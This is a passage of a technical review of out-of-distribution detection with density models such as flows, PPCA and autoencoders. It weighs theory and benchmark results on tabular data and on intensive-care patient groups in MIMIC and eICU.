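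$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p] = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\left[\mathrm{KL}(q_i\,\|\,p_i) + H(q_i) - H(p_i)\right].$$

In the Gaussian example, each feature contributes 0.318 − 0.693 = −0.375 nats.

Theorem 5.4 covers features with different distributions. It assumes that the total gap is already negative. The proof drops the divergences, which are never negative, and replaces every entropy difference with the lowest one:

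$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p] \;\ge\; d\,\min_i\,\delta_i, \qquad \delta_i = H(q_i) - H(p_i).$$

The right-hand side falls linearly as $d$ grows, but it is only a lower bound, so this does not prove that the gap itself gets worse.

In a variant of the Gaussian example, the OOD data has half the usual standard deviation in one feature and the same distribution as the training data in all the others. The gap is −0.375 nats for any number of features, because the others contribute nothing, while the bound is −69.3 nats with 100 features. The AUROC rises towards chance as features are added, from 0.295 with one feature to about 0.485 with 100, because the uninformative features add noise to both sets of likelihoods.

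Corollary 5.5 adds the required condition that every feature contributes a negative amount on its own. The gap is then at most $d$ times the contribution closest to zero, so it becomes steadily more negative as features are added, as long as that contribution does not shrink towards zero. Corollary 5.6 uses this to give an upper bound on the AUROC, provided the log-likelihoods do not vary too much. When their variance grows in proportion to $d$, the bound falls in proportion to $1/d$. For the two Gaussians, it is about $3.8/d$, or 0.38 with ten features and 0.04 with 100.

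This condition is hard to meet in a real table. The corollary does not apply if even one feature has the same distribution in both datasets or varies more widely in the OOD data. Theorem 5.7 allows features to depend on each other within separate blocks, which is more realistic for medical measurements, but it also gives only a lower bound.

To test the prediction, Kim and colleagues reduced images to a smaller number of approximately independent components and trained a fully connected RealNVP on them. The AUROCs were:

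| Training data / OOD data | 1,024 components | 512 | 256 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.231 | 0.292 | 0.298 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.084 | 0.116 | 0.204 | 0.349 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.121 | 0.178 | 0.275 | 0.471 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.852 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-100 | 0.993 | 0.954 | 0.914 | 0.862 |
| SVHN / CelebA | 0.998 | 0.981 | 0.972 | 0.948 |

For CIFAR-100 against SVHN, the AUROC rose from 0.0843 with 1,024 components to 0.3490 with 30. The reversal weakened for all three training sets, and detection in the opposite direction became worse, as the theory predicts. However, removing components also discards information, which would push the AUROC towards 0.5 in both directions whether or not the theory is right.

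All three reversals remained with 30 components, a size well within the range of ordinary tables. The two Gaussians had an AUROC of 0.02 in only ten dimensions, which shows even more clearly that a reversal doesn't require many features. Having few features makes a reversal milder, but something else must explain why 46 of the 47 tables had none.

The evidence from an actual table that high dimensionality harms detection is weak. Kim and colleagues tested InternetAds, which has 1,555 features, the most in ADBench. They compressed it to 500 principal components and then to fewer. The AUROC of NICE rose from 0.818 with 500 components to 0.858 with 450, then fell to 0.824 with 375. It was 0.875 with the original 1,555 features, higher than with any of the reduced versions. Kim and colleagues do not consider these results conclusive.

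Having a large number of features can also cause a different problem, which comes from the trained model. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained flows on one Gaussian and tested them on another with the same spread but a different mean. The two Gaussians have equal entropy, so a perfect density would give the OOD data lower likelihoods on average. Yet the AUROC of NICE fell towards 0.5 as the number of features grew. For the larger differences in mean, the drop came between 1,000 and 5,000 features, but for the smaller ones it began at around 50. The problem disappeared when they changed the activation function inside the networks, and swapping the two Gaussians gave an AUROC of 1 in most cases. They did not find the same effect in real data.

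### Do weaker correlations prevent reversals?

The second reason is how strongly features depend on each other. A table's columns are more varied than pixels and have no fixed arrangement, so a flow has fewer general shortcuts to learn.

Kim and colleagues measured dependence indirectly, by dividing a dataset's intrinsic dimension by its ambient dimension, which is the number of features. Two columns that always move together add only one intrinsic dimension, so strong dependence gives a low ratio. They estimated the intrinsic dimension for the whole dataset, instead of around a single input, by comparing each record's distances to its two nearest neighbours.

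| Dataset | Intrinsic dimension | Ratio to number of features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 11 | 0.004 |
| SVHN (images) | 7 | 0.002 |
| MNIST (images) | 15 | 0.019 |
| landsat (table) | 14 | 0.389 |
| satellite (table) | 15 | 0.417 |
| magicgamma (table) | 7 | 0.700 |
| waveform (table) | 17 | 0.810 |

The estimated dimensions of images and tables differ greatly, though the exact values are uncertain. These estimates tend to be too low when the true dimension is high, so the values for images may be underestimates.

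It is less clear that the ratio predicts how well a flow detects anomalies. Kim and colleagues found a ratio below 0.5 on 82% of the 28 tables where NICE ranked third or lower. That would support their explanation only if low ratios were clearly less common among the other 19 tables, where NICE ranked first or second.

ADBench includes ten datasets of image and text embeddings, and NICE did better than every other neural detector on nine of them. On embeddings of CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.953. Those embeddings have 512 features and an estimated intrinsic dimension of 23, a ratio of 0.045. This is about ten times the ratio for CIFAR-10 pixels, which Kim and colleagues take as support for their explanation. But it is also far below the ratios of the four tables above, so good detection does not require a ratio that high.

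A high ratio does not guarantee good detection either. The 100-dimensional Gaussians have independent features, so their true ratio is 1, yet their likelihood ranking reverses almost completely. Weak correlations can keep a flow from learning shortcuts that apply to foreign data, but they don't help when the foreign data are so concentrated that even a correct density ranks them higher.

### What kinds of anomalies does the benchmark contain?

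Under a correct density, the likelihood ranking reverses on average only if the anomalies are more concentrated than the normal records. Neither explanation covers whether this is true in ADBench. If anomalies usually vary more widely than normal records, the difference in entropy helps the detector, and more features would make detection easier. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the true entropies are unknown for real data, and that the type of anomaly may partly explain why reversals are rare.

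Their tests with artificial anomalies do not fill this gap. They generated four kinds from models fitted to the satellite table:

- Local anomalies have the same centres as the normal records but five times the covariance.
- Global anomalies are spread evenly over a range slightly wider than that of the data.
- Clustered anomalies have the usual covariance but centres moved to five times their original values.
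- Dependency anomalies keep the distribution of each column but remove the relations between columns.

NICE reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on all four types of anomaly. But none of the four forms a compact group inside the normal data, where the theory predicts a reversal. Local, global and dependency anomalies are more spread out than the normal records, and clustered anomalies lie elsewhere. Multiplying the covariance by 0.25 instead of 5 would have tested the prediction.

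Kim and colleagues also chose the settings using anomaly labels, which a hospital would lack. For NICE, they tried 27 combinations of learning rate, network width and number of layers, and kept the one with the highest AUROC averaged over all 47 tables. They chose the rivals' settings in the same way, so the comparison is reasonably fair, although the number of options differed and two of the older methods had none. Choosing the best settings separately for each table would have raised NICE's mean AUROC by only 0.012, to 0.869, and DRL's by 0.023, to 0.860, roughly halving NICE's lead. These figures do not show how much worse NICE would do if its settings were chosen without labelled anomalies.

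Training on normal records alone also requires labels, to exclude the anomalies. Kim and colleagues mixed anomalies into the training data for three tables. As the anomalies rose from 1% to 5% of the number of normal records, the AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.875 on annthyroid, from 0.903 to 0.862 on cardio and from 0.920 to 0.901 on letter. A hospital that had overlooked a few unusual patients in its training data would therefore lose some accuracy but not most of it. NICE also did well on several tables made up mostly of categorical columns, which raise separate questions for density models.

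ADBench differs from the hospital problem mainly in what its labels mean. They mark records that count as anomalous for the purpose of each table, such as fraudulent payments. Researchers who withhold a population group, such as all patients under 70, choose it by a characteristic that need not make any patient's measurements unusual. A good result on fraud is therefore weak evidence that a model will detect such a group. A flow trained on intensive-care records, which are also tabular, has produced likelihood reversals.

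## How can a group differ on many features and still lie among the training data?

Ulmer and colleagues suggest that density models miss some patient groups because these groups are "interspersed with the remaining training population". The average values of such a group differ significantly from those of the training data on many features, but its individual records lie among the training records. Their example is planned (elective) admissions in eICU, which differed significantly on 81% of the features but looked mixed with the other patients in a two-dimensional plot.

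The calculations below illustrate how this can happen. They use the size of the Boston dataset but assume Gaussian features with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the training data. Hospital features are less regular, so the AUROCs are not estimates for any real group.

### A significant difference in one feature

The Boston training set held about 14,800 stays. Suppose that a group of 1,500 patients averages 0.1 standard deviations higher on one feature. Welch's t-test divides this difference by its standard error:

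$$z = \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{1/14{,}800 + 1/1{,}500}} \approx 3.7 .$$

Chance alone would produce a difference this large about twice in 10,000 tests, far below the 1% level that Ulmer and colleagues used.

The feature is nearly useless for telling a group member from a training patient. The difference in its value between a random group member and a random training patient has mean 0.1 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so the group member has the higher value with probability $\Phi(0.1/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.53$, where $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. This probability is the AUROC of the feature used alone. An AUROC of 0.90 would require a shift of 1.8 standard deviations.

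Having more patients in a group makes the estimate of its average more precise, but it doesn't move any patient farther from the others. The percentage of significant features therefore depends partly on the group's size. If all 588 features had a shift of 0.1, the test would find about 87% of them significant in a group of 1,500 patients but only 19% in a group of 300.

### Adding up 588 small shifts

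Many weak features can still separate patients well in combination. Suppose that all 588 features shift by 0.1 and vary independently. A classifier trained on labelled records from both populations could learn to add the features up. The group's sum is higher by 58.8 on average, and the sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{588} \approx 24.2$, so the populations lie 2.42 standard deviations apart. The AUROC is

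$$\Phi\left(\frac{2.42}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.96 .$$

In this example, the sum ranks patients in the same order as the ratio of the two densities, so no other score for a single record can have a higher AUROC.

The exact density of the training data ranks patients by their squared distance from the centre. An unshifted feature contributes 1 to this distance on average, and a shifted one contributes $1 + 0.1^2 = 1.01$. The average squared distance is therefore 588 for training patients and 593.88 for the group, with variances of 1,176 and about 1,200. The AUROC of the density score is approximately

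$$\Phi\left(\frac{5.88}{\sqrt{1{,}176 + 1{,}200}}\right) = \Phi(0.12) \approx 0.55 .$$

At a threshold that flags 5% of training patients, the density score would flag about 7% of the group, and the classifier would flag 78%.

The classifier does much better because it has learned the direction of the shift. Adding 0.1 to every feature moves a patient away from the centre on features that were above average and towards it on those that were below. These changes nearly cancel in the squared distance, but the shifts all add up in the sum of the features. The density score would also reach 0.96 if every feature shifted by about 0.39.

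### Features that repeat each other

The assumption of independence matters a great deal. The 588 features come from 14 clinical variables, with 42 statistics for each. For example, the mean heart rate over the first half of the recording includes all the measurements used for the mean over the first quarter. The variables also overlap. Three are blood pressures, and four come from the Glasgow coma scale, a measure of consciousness, as three component scores and their total.

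In the extreme case, each variable supplies one independent signal and its 42 features are exact copies. Every feature still differs by 0.1 and still gives $z \approx 3.7$, because the t-test considers each one separately. But copies add no information, so the populations now lie only $0.1\sqrt{14} \approx 0.37$ standard deviations apart. The best labelled classifier falls to

$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.37}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.60 ,$$

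and the exact density of the 14 signals to 0.51. The expected share of significant features has not changed.

Real features are not exact copies of each other, and small departures from a strong correlation can be informative. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.95. If both shift up by 0.1, the best classifier has an AUROC of 0.53, about the same as with one feature alone. If one shifts up and the other down, the AUROC is 0.67, because the two features rarely move in opposite directions among patients in the training data.

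D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, prove a general version of this trade-off. Their subject is the comparison of treated and untreated patients, but the result holds for any two populations. They assume strict overlap, meaning that the features never determine membership beyond a certain confidence: for every record, the probability of belonging to either population stays between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$. No classifier can then be right more than a share $1-\eta$ of the time. For two populations of equal size and $d$ standardised features, the average difference in means satisfies

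$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\left|\mu_0^{(k)} - \mu_1^{(k)}\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{d}}\,\sqrt{(1-b)\left(\tfrac{1}{b}-1\right)}, \qquad b = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta},$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, a measure of how strongly the features move together.

With $\eta = 0.1$ and 588 uncorrelated features, $\lambda$ is 1 and the average difference can be at most 0.11 standard deviations. If the 588 features are instead 14 signals copied 42 times each, $\lambda$ is 42 and the limit rises to 0.71. A group that differs substantially on hundreds of features can overlap with the training data in this strict sense only if the features largely repeat each other. Gaussian features with different means never satisfy strict overlap, because group membership becomes almost certain far enough into the tails. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the examples above,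 although they follow the same pattern.

### Large differences that a density score misses

A group can also differ strongly on one feature and remain hard to detect. Suppose one of 588 independent features shifts by 2.42 standard deviations and the rest stay the same. The best classifier and the exact density have the same AUROCs as before, 0.96 and 0.55, because both AUROCs depend only on the total length of the shift. A density model of the shifted feature alone would reach 0.92, because it would exclude the random variation of the other 587 features, which obscures the difference in the full density.

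| Illustration | Features expected to differ at the 1% level | Best labelled classifier | Exact density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 588 independent features, each shifted by 0.1 | 87% | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| 14 signals copied 42 times, each shifted by 0.1 | 87% | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| One of 588 independent features shifted by 2.42 | 1% | 0.96 | 0.55 |

The t-test percentage predicts neither AUROC. Most of the 1% in the last row consists of unchanged features that reach significance by chance.

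Other groups match the training data in the distribution of each feature and differ only in how the features are related. Suppose that heart rate and blood pressure have a correlation of 0.8 in the training patients and −0.8 in a new group, where heart rate tends to rise as blood pressure falls. Each measurement has the same distribution in both groups, so a t-test on either one finds no difference beyond chance.

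A model that multiplies a separate density for each feature ranks patients by $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, and its AUROC is exactly 0.50. For example, it gives a patient whose heart rate is 1.5 standard deviations above average and whose blood pressure is 1.5 below a score of 4.5, the same as a patient with both values 1.5 above. Under the exact joint density, the first patient's squared distance is 22.5 and the second's is 2.5. Only about one training patient in 77,000 lies as far out as the first, while the second is ordinary.

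The joint density raises the AUROC to 0.70. The best classifier trained on labels scores each patient by the product $-x_1x_2$ and reaches 0.90, but a linear classifier would stay at 0.50 because the means are equal.

Modelling the relation between features doesn't always help. The density score can miss a relation that appears only in the new group, as in Zhang and colleagues' example of two laboratory values. If the measurements vary independently in the training data but have a correlation of 0.8 in the new group, the exact joint density has an AUROC of 0.45.

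### The ceiling on any detector

When two distributions overlap, they limit every detector, including one trained on labelled examples of both. The limit depends on their total variation distance, which *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) defines as the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)| .$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

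"The detector flags this record" is one such event. The share of OOD records that a detector flags can therefore exceed its false-alarm rate by at most TV, whatever the threshold. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, add up this limit over all false-alarm rates, with the detection rate capped at 1, to get

$$\mathrm{AUROC} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{TV}^2 .$$

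Both works study how to tell machine-written text from human text, but the inequality also applies to patients. In the example with 588 independent features, TV is 0.77 and the ceiling is 0.97. With 14 independent signals, TV is 0.15 and the ceiling is 0.64.

The best classifiers in these examples reached 0.96 and 0.60, slightly below the ceilings. A detector based on the likelihood ratio attains the largest possible gap between detection and false-alarm rates, but in general only at the threshold where the two densities are equal. At other thresholds the gap is usually smaller, which puts the area under the curve below the ceiling. Chakraborty and colleagues nevertheless describe this detector as attaining the ceiling. The ceiling applies to detectors that judge one record at a time, and it rises when a detector can judge several records from the same source together.

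Dropping features can never raise TV, because the full record contains everything the shorter one does. It can still improve a density score. In the example with one shifted feature, it raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.92.

### What a better density model could cure

Ulmer and colleagues hoped that more powerful density models might distinguish the groups their simple ones missed. Whether this can work depends on why the simple models missed a group.

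If the distributions truly overlap, as with the 14 signals, no model of the same features can separate individual patients, so the hospital would need to measure something else.

A better density model would not help with many small independent shifts either, since the score of 0.55 already came from the exact density. The detector would need to know the direction of the shift, which the training data do not contain. The same is true when one feature shifts a lot but the unchanged features mask it. Selecting the right feature would fix that miss, but the selection needs information from outside the density. For instance, *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* (Lu and Ishwaran, 2026) compares patients only on features that help predict the outcome.

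A better model can help if the training data contain a relation that the current model ignores or represents badly. PPCA with 15 hidden dimensions learns separate variances for 15 directions and gives the remaining 573 a common noise variance. Suppose this common variance is 0.1, but the training patients' variance along one of those 573 directions is only 0.01. A patient who differs from the mean by 0.5 in that direction adds 2.5 to the squared distance under PPCA, but would add 25 under the correct covariance. A more flexible model could learn the smaller variance, which would help if the new group differs in such directions.

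### Why a mixed plot is weak evidence

The plot of elective admissions used t-SNE, a method that places high-dimensional records on a plane so that similar records tend to lie close together. For each record $i$, t-SNE gives every other record $j$ a weight $w_{ij}$ that shrinks with the distance $r_{ij}$ between them. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives the similarity:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_{k \ne i} w_{ik}}, \qquad w_{ij} = e^{-r_{ij}^2/(2s_i^2)} .$$

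The width $s_i$ depends on how crowded the region is. The method then moves the points on the plane until their similarities, calculated with a different formula, match the original ones as closely as possible.

Because t-SNE uses only distances between pairs, it can mix populations that a classifier separates well. In the example with 588 independent shifts, the squared distance between two patients averages 1,176 within a population and 1,182 across populations, with a standard deviation of about 69. A group member is closer to a random fellow member than to a random training patient in only 53% of comparisons. If there were ten times as many training patients as group members, most of a group member's nearest neighbours would be training patients. A t-SNE plot of these records would probably look thoroughly mixed, although the best classifier has an AUROC of 0.96.

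Mapping the data to a plane also adds distortion. Li and Mossel (2026) prove in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* that for many points drawn from a high-dimensional sphere, any map into a bounded region of the plane puts nearly every point very close to some point that was originally far away. They also show that the best solution by t-SNE's criterion can squeeze nearly all of these points into a tiny region. In practice the algorithm usually stops at another solution, so the second result does not describe every plot.

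A plot with clear clusters is not reliable either. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, point out that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the plot unchanged, because in the formula above it multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, which cancels. Strongly and weakly separated data can therefore produce identical plots. They built a weakly clustered counterpart to a real dataset of 2,638 cells, and the plots of the two datasets were nearly indistinguishable. In another experiment, adding a single point at the centre of two high-dimensional Gaussian clusters destroyed their visible separation. The plot in which MIMIC-III and eICU barely overlap therefore does not show how far apart the two databases are.

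### Training a classifier on the labels

A labelled classifier measures separation directly. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure:

1. Label the records of one sample 0 and those of the other 1, with equal numbers of each.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the records set aside.
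5. Compare that accuracy with the 50% expected if both samples came from the same distribution.

When the samples are of equal size, the classifier's odds for a record, $f(x)/(1-f(x))$, estimate the ratio of the two densities. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses these odds to approximate the likelihood-ratio test. A well-trained classifier therefore approximates the best possible detector for that group. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016) found in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* that, for two Gaussians with equal covariance, a test based on a linear classifier's accuracy detects a difference in means at the best achievable rate.

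Statistical significance can mislead here too. With 900 test records, chance accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points, so any accuracy above about 52.7% is significant at the 5% level. The best classifier for the 14-signal group is right 57% of the time and would almost always pass this test, although its AUROC is only 0.60. For interspersion, the size of the AUROC matters, not statistical significance.

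Medical researchers already use such classifiers, which they call membership models, to compare patient samples. *Predicting prolonged work absence due to musculoskeletal disorders* describes one that predicts whether a person belongs to the development or the validation sample. That model also included the patients' outcomes, which a detector would not have. A c-statistic (another name for the AUROC) near 0.5 indicates a similar mix of patients. In *Pitfalls of single-study external validation*, which concerns patients with bleeding around the brain, the c-statistic was 0.69 for one cohort and above 0.80 for five others.

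*Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) matched 844 Black and 844 White intensive care patients in eICU on age, sex, diagnosis and severity, then trained classifiers to predict recorded race or ethnicity from vital signs. Typical values were close, such as heart rates of 87 and 84 beats per minute, but the best classifier reached an AUROC of 0.74. By this measure, the groups clearly differ but overlap considerably. Pulse oximetry, which measures blood oxygen through the skin and is affected by skin colour, contributed most to the predictions.

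Their results also show that a weak classifier can make two groups look more alike than they are. Logistic regression reached only 0.61 with all the vital signs, but 0.73 with just heart rate, respiratory rate and pulse oximetry. Removing features cannot improve the best possible classifier, so 0.61 underestimates how separable the groups were.

If the classifier does well and the density model does badly, further tests can narrow down the cause. A high AUROC from one feature alone suggests a shift in that feature that the others obscure. To test for a changed relation between features, one can shuffle each column separately within each sample and retrain the classifier. Shuffling preserves each feature's distribution but breaks the relations between features, so if the AUROC falls to 0.5, the difference lay in those relations.

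All of this requires labelled members of the group. Researchers have these when they withhold a known group from training, but a hospital facing an unforeseen group does not. The estimate is also too low when the group is small. In the example with 588 independent shifts, a linear classifier that learned the direction of the shift from 50 group members would reach an AUROC of about 0.84 instead of 0.96, even if it knew the spread of every feature exactly.

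## Which patient groups have density models missed?

Three studies, from 2020, 2021 and 2023, tested density models on groups of intensive-care patients that were missing from the training data. The models flagged patients on a ventilator, patients from another hospital database, and newborns among adults. They missed most groups defined by age, sex, ethnicity or diagnosis. These results apply to the models and features of their time, and they are not fully independent because Giovanni Cinà co-wrote all three papers.

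### Age, sex, ethnicity and diagnosis

In 2020, Ulmer and colleagues tested 11 patient groups on MIMIC-III and ten on eICU. They compared two density-based detectors, PPCA and an autoencoder, with eight mortality predictors whose own uncertainty served as the novelty score. A predictor counts as uncertain if, for example, its estimated risk of death is close to 50%, or if several copies of the network give different estimates. The table lists seven of the groups, with each group's size relative to the full training set and the share of the 588 features on which it differed significantly.

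| Withheld group | Size, MIMIC-III | Features that differ | Size, eICU | Features that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborns | 15% | 70% | – | – |
| Elective admissions | 13% | 64% | 17% | 81% |
| Emergency or urgent admissions | 87% | 59% | 3% | 62% |
| Acute or unspecified renal failure | 20% | 57% | 14% | 75% |
| Black patients | 10% | 51% | 12% | 52% |
| Thyroid disorders | 8% | 39% | 3% | 39% |
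| Women | 45% | 31% | 45% | 50% |

The detectors reliably distinguished only newborns from the training patients. Everyone else in the cohort was an adult, and newborns differed on more features than any other MIMIC-III group. Elective admissions in eICU differed on even more features, but the detectors missed them. PPCA and the autoencoder performed poorly on many groups, though less poorly than the predictors' uncertainty did.

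Ulmer and colleagues hoped more powerful density models would separate the groups that seemed interspersed with the training patients. In 2023, Azizmalayeri and colleagues tried several such models on newer versions of the data, with 54,826 patients from eICU and 18,180 from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. They compared seven density-based detectors with 17 detectors that use a trained mortality predictor.

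The Mahalanobis detector was the strongest of those 17 on patients from another database. It takes the predictor's internal features, fits one Gaussian to the patients who died and another to those who survived, and measures a new patient's distance from these Gaussians, scaled by their spread. It therefore works much like a simple density model of embeddings. Its results depend on the predictor. The table below uses a residual network (ResNet), the predictor that gave the best results on the other database.

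The table gives AUROCs for this detector and six of the density-based ones. The seventh, HI-VAE, is a model for mixed-type data, which the next section covers. DUE combines a neural network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from the training data. In the first two columns, the training patients came from the first database and the OOD patients came from the second. In the other columns, the training patients were over 70, white, from the cardiovascular intensive care unit, or admitted for surgery on the same day, and the other patients in the same database were OOD.

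| Detector | eICU / MIMIC-IV | MIMIC-IV / eICU | Age, eICU | Age, MIMIC-IV | Ethnicity, eICU | Care unit, MIMIC-IV | Same-day surgery, MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPCA | 0.967 | 0.998 | 0.513 | 0.568 | 0.591 | 0.751 | 0.614 |
| Autoencoder | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.500 | 0.568 | 0.551 | 0.794 | 0.631 |
| VAE | 0.958 | 0.998 | 0.501 | 0.570 | 0.554 | 0.797 | 0.632 |
| Flow | 1.000 | 0.874 | 0.497 | 0.516 | 0.611 | 0.318 | 0.440 |
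| Local outlier factor | 0.965 | 0.992 | 0.495 | 0.553 | 0.560 | 0.735 | 0.605 |
| DUE | 0.734 | 0.982 | 0.495 | 0.516 | 0.537 | 0.598 | 0.571 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.969 | 0.997 | 0.516 | 0.554 | 0.584 | 0.740 | 0.622 |

Using a more powerful model did not help separate patients by age. The flow performed at chance in eICU and worse than PPCA in MIMIC-IV. With the autoencoder, a threshold that flagged 95% of the younger eICU patients would also have flagged 94% of the older ones. When the detectors in the table were trained on women and used to detect men, their AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.53 in both databases.

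For ethnicity, the result depended on which group the detectors were trained on. Detectors trained on white patients scored everyone else as slightly more unusual. The same detectors trained on African American patients had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.50, no better than chance. Overlap between the groups probably doesn't fully explain these low AUROCs, because Velichkovska and colleagues' classifiers separated matched Black and white patients in eICU with an AUROC of up to 0.74. That comparison is only approximate, since the two studies used different patients and features.

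### Other hospitals and extreme values

The same detectors did far better on patients from another database. Most of the AUROCs in the first two columns above are over 0.95, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues describe far-OOD detection as almost solved. In the 2020 study, PPCA and the autoencoder were already the best detectors, whether they were trained on MIMIC-III and tested on eICU or the reverse.

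A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. When trained on eICU, the autoencoder would have to flag 17.5% of ordinary eICU patients to catch 95% of those from MIMIC-IV. When trained on MIMIC-IV, it would have to flag only 0.2% of ordinary MIMIC-IV patients to catch 95% of those from eICU.

It is also unclear whether the detectors recognised differences in the patients or in how often they were measured. In both studies, the features included how many times each variable was measured in each of the seven time periods. If nurses in one database recorded heart rate every hour and those in the other every 15 minutes, a detector could separate the databases almost perfectly even if the patients were equally ill. The predictors' good results across MIMIC-III and eICU are consistent with this possibility but do not prove it.

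Density-based detectors also respond to single extreme values. In an artificial test, Ulmer and colleagues multiplied one randomly chosen feature by a factor of 10 to 10,000 and repeated this for 100 features. As the factor increased, most predictors became more confident, while PPCA and the autoencoder detected the altered records more easily. Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated the test on eICU with a factor of 1,000, and the autoencoder, PPCA and local outlier factor reached AUROCs of about 0.90. Some of the remaining misses may come from the test itself, because multiplying a zero leaves the record unchanged. If a fifth of the values were zero, even a perfect detector could not exceed an AUROC of 0.90.

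Real patient groups seldom stand out by a single extreme value. Ulmer and colleagues point out that a change in the patient population usually appears as a new combination of values, and their density models did poorly at detecting such groups.

### Patients whose treatment or illness changes their measurements

The most encouraging results come from Amsterdam, where Zadorozhny and colleagues compared six detectors in 2021 on hospital records with 56 features, 49 of them continuous. One detector was a masked autoregressive flow, which models each feature using the ones before it.

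All detectors except DUE gave higher novelty scores to records from before a patient's last day in intensive care the further the patient was from discharge. The flow almost perfectly separated patients who were four to five days from discharge. Detectors also gave higher scores to patients on a ventilator or on continuous blood filtration for kidney failure, and the flow separated both groups most clearly. No feature directly recorded the use of either device, but one feature was tidal volume, the amount of air in each breath, which ventilators routinely measure.

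In the medication test, the OOD patients had received enoximone (57 patients), which strengthens the heartbeat, or norepinephrine (774 patients), which narrows blood vessels to raise blood pressure. The flow reached AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.98. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether this test used the version of the data with the 56 features or the version with 150, of which 84 were categorical, so the result does not show whether the flow can handle many categorical columns.

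For COVID-19, the flow's AUROC was above 0.90, compared with a little over 0.70 for PPCA, the autoencoder and the VAE. The patients were treated in the same intensive care unit, but their records came from a separate collection, the Dutch Data Warehouse, whereas the records the hospital has released from its main database end in 2016. The flow may therefore have detected newer equipment or a different way of extracting the data. Its AUROC was also above 0.90 for 140 patients with suspected COVID-19, as one would expect if it detected either the separate collection or severe respiratory illness in general. Scoring other patients from the same collection and months would help to distinguish these explanations.

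Some of the Amsterdam groups were too small to support any conclusion. Patients who died in intensive care were OOD because they could not be readmitted, and most models detected them more easily than patients transferred to another hospital. But only ten patients had died, and Zadorozhny and colleagues divided them into six without an autopsy and four with one. The flow did poorly on the group of four, which they thought might be because that version of the data had many categorical features. With only four patients, though, one patient's score can change the AUROC by as much as 0.25.

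### A likelihood reversal in hospital records

Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained models on MIMIC-IV patients first admitted to the cardiovascular intensive care unit and treated patients from all other units as OOD. The autoencoder reached an AUROC of 0.794, but the flow reached only 0.318. In about 68% of pairs of one OOD and one in-distribution patient, the flow gave the OOD patient the higher likelihood, the reverse of what a detector needs. The flow's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.039 across five runs, too small for one bad run to explain the reversal.

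The criterion that Kim and colleagues proposed for tabular data has two conditions, and the flow's result clearly meets the first. All six other density-based detectors did better. The second condition concerns the smallest lead among those rivals, which belonged to DUE:

$$0.598 - 0.318 = 0.280 .$$

This is just below 0.3, the smallest margin that Kim and colleagues originally tried, so the result would not count as a failure at that setting. It would count if DUE were left out, because the smallest lead would then be 0.417, for local outlier factor. Adding the detectors that use a trained predictor would instead reduce the smallest lead to 0.124, because one of them, which checks correlations inside the network, reached 0.442. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict can depend on which detectors are compared.

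The flow's failure is large for tabular data. DUE led it by 0.280, while the largest lead any rival had over the flow on the 47 ADBench tables was 0.166. The flow also scored below chance on the same-day surgery split, at 0.440, while the other six methods reached at least 0.571.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues do not explain the reversal. A correct density could produce one if patients from the other units were much more similar to one another than the cardiovascular patients were. That seems unlikely because the group pools every other unit, although the published AUROCs cannot rule it out. An error in the learned density is at least as plausible. The model was a masked autoregressive flow, a type that Kim and colleagues also had trouble training stably.

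Reversing the flow's score would not solve the problem. It would raise the AUROC on the care-unit split only to 0.682, still below PPCA's 0.751, and would lower the AUROC for detecting eICU patients from 0.874 to 0.126. The autoencoder also has a high false-alarm rate on the care-unit split. To catch 95% of patients from other units, it would have to wrongly flag 73% of the cardiovascular patients.

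### Why do the studies disagree?

The type of group explains much of the difference. Ventilation, drugs that support the circulation and the days before discharge are all associated with abnormal measurements. Being under 70 is not necessarily associated with them, and a patient with a treated thyroid disorder may have the same heart rate and blood pressure as anyone else. The breadth of the training data also matters. Patients about to leave intensive care are a fairly stable group, as are patients from a single specialised unit compared with those from many hospitals. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attribute the near-chance results in eICU to the variety of its patients and to the similarity between the OOD groups and the training data.

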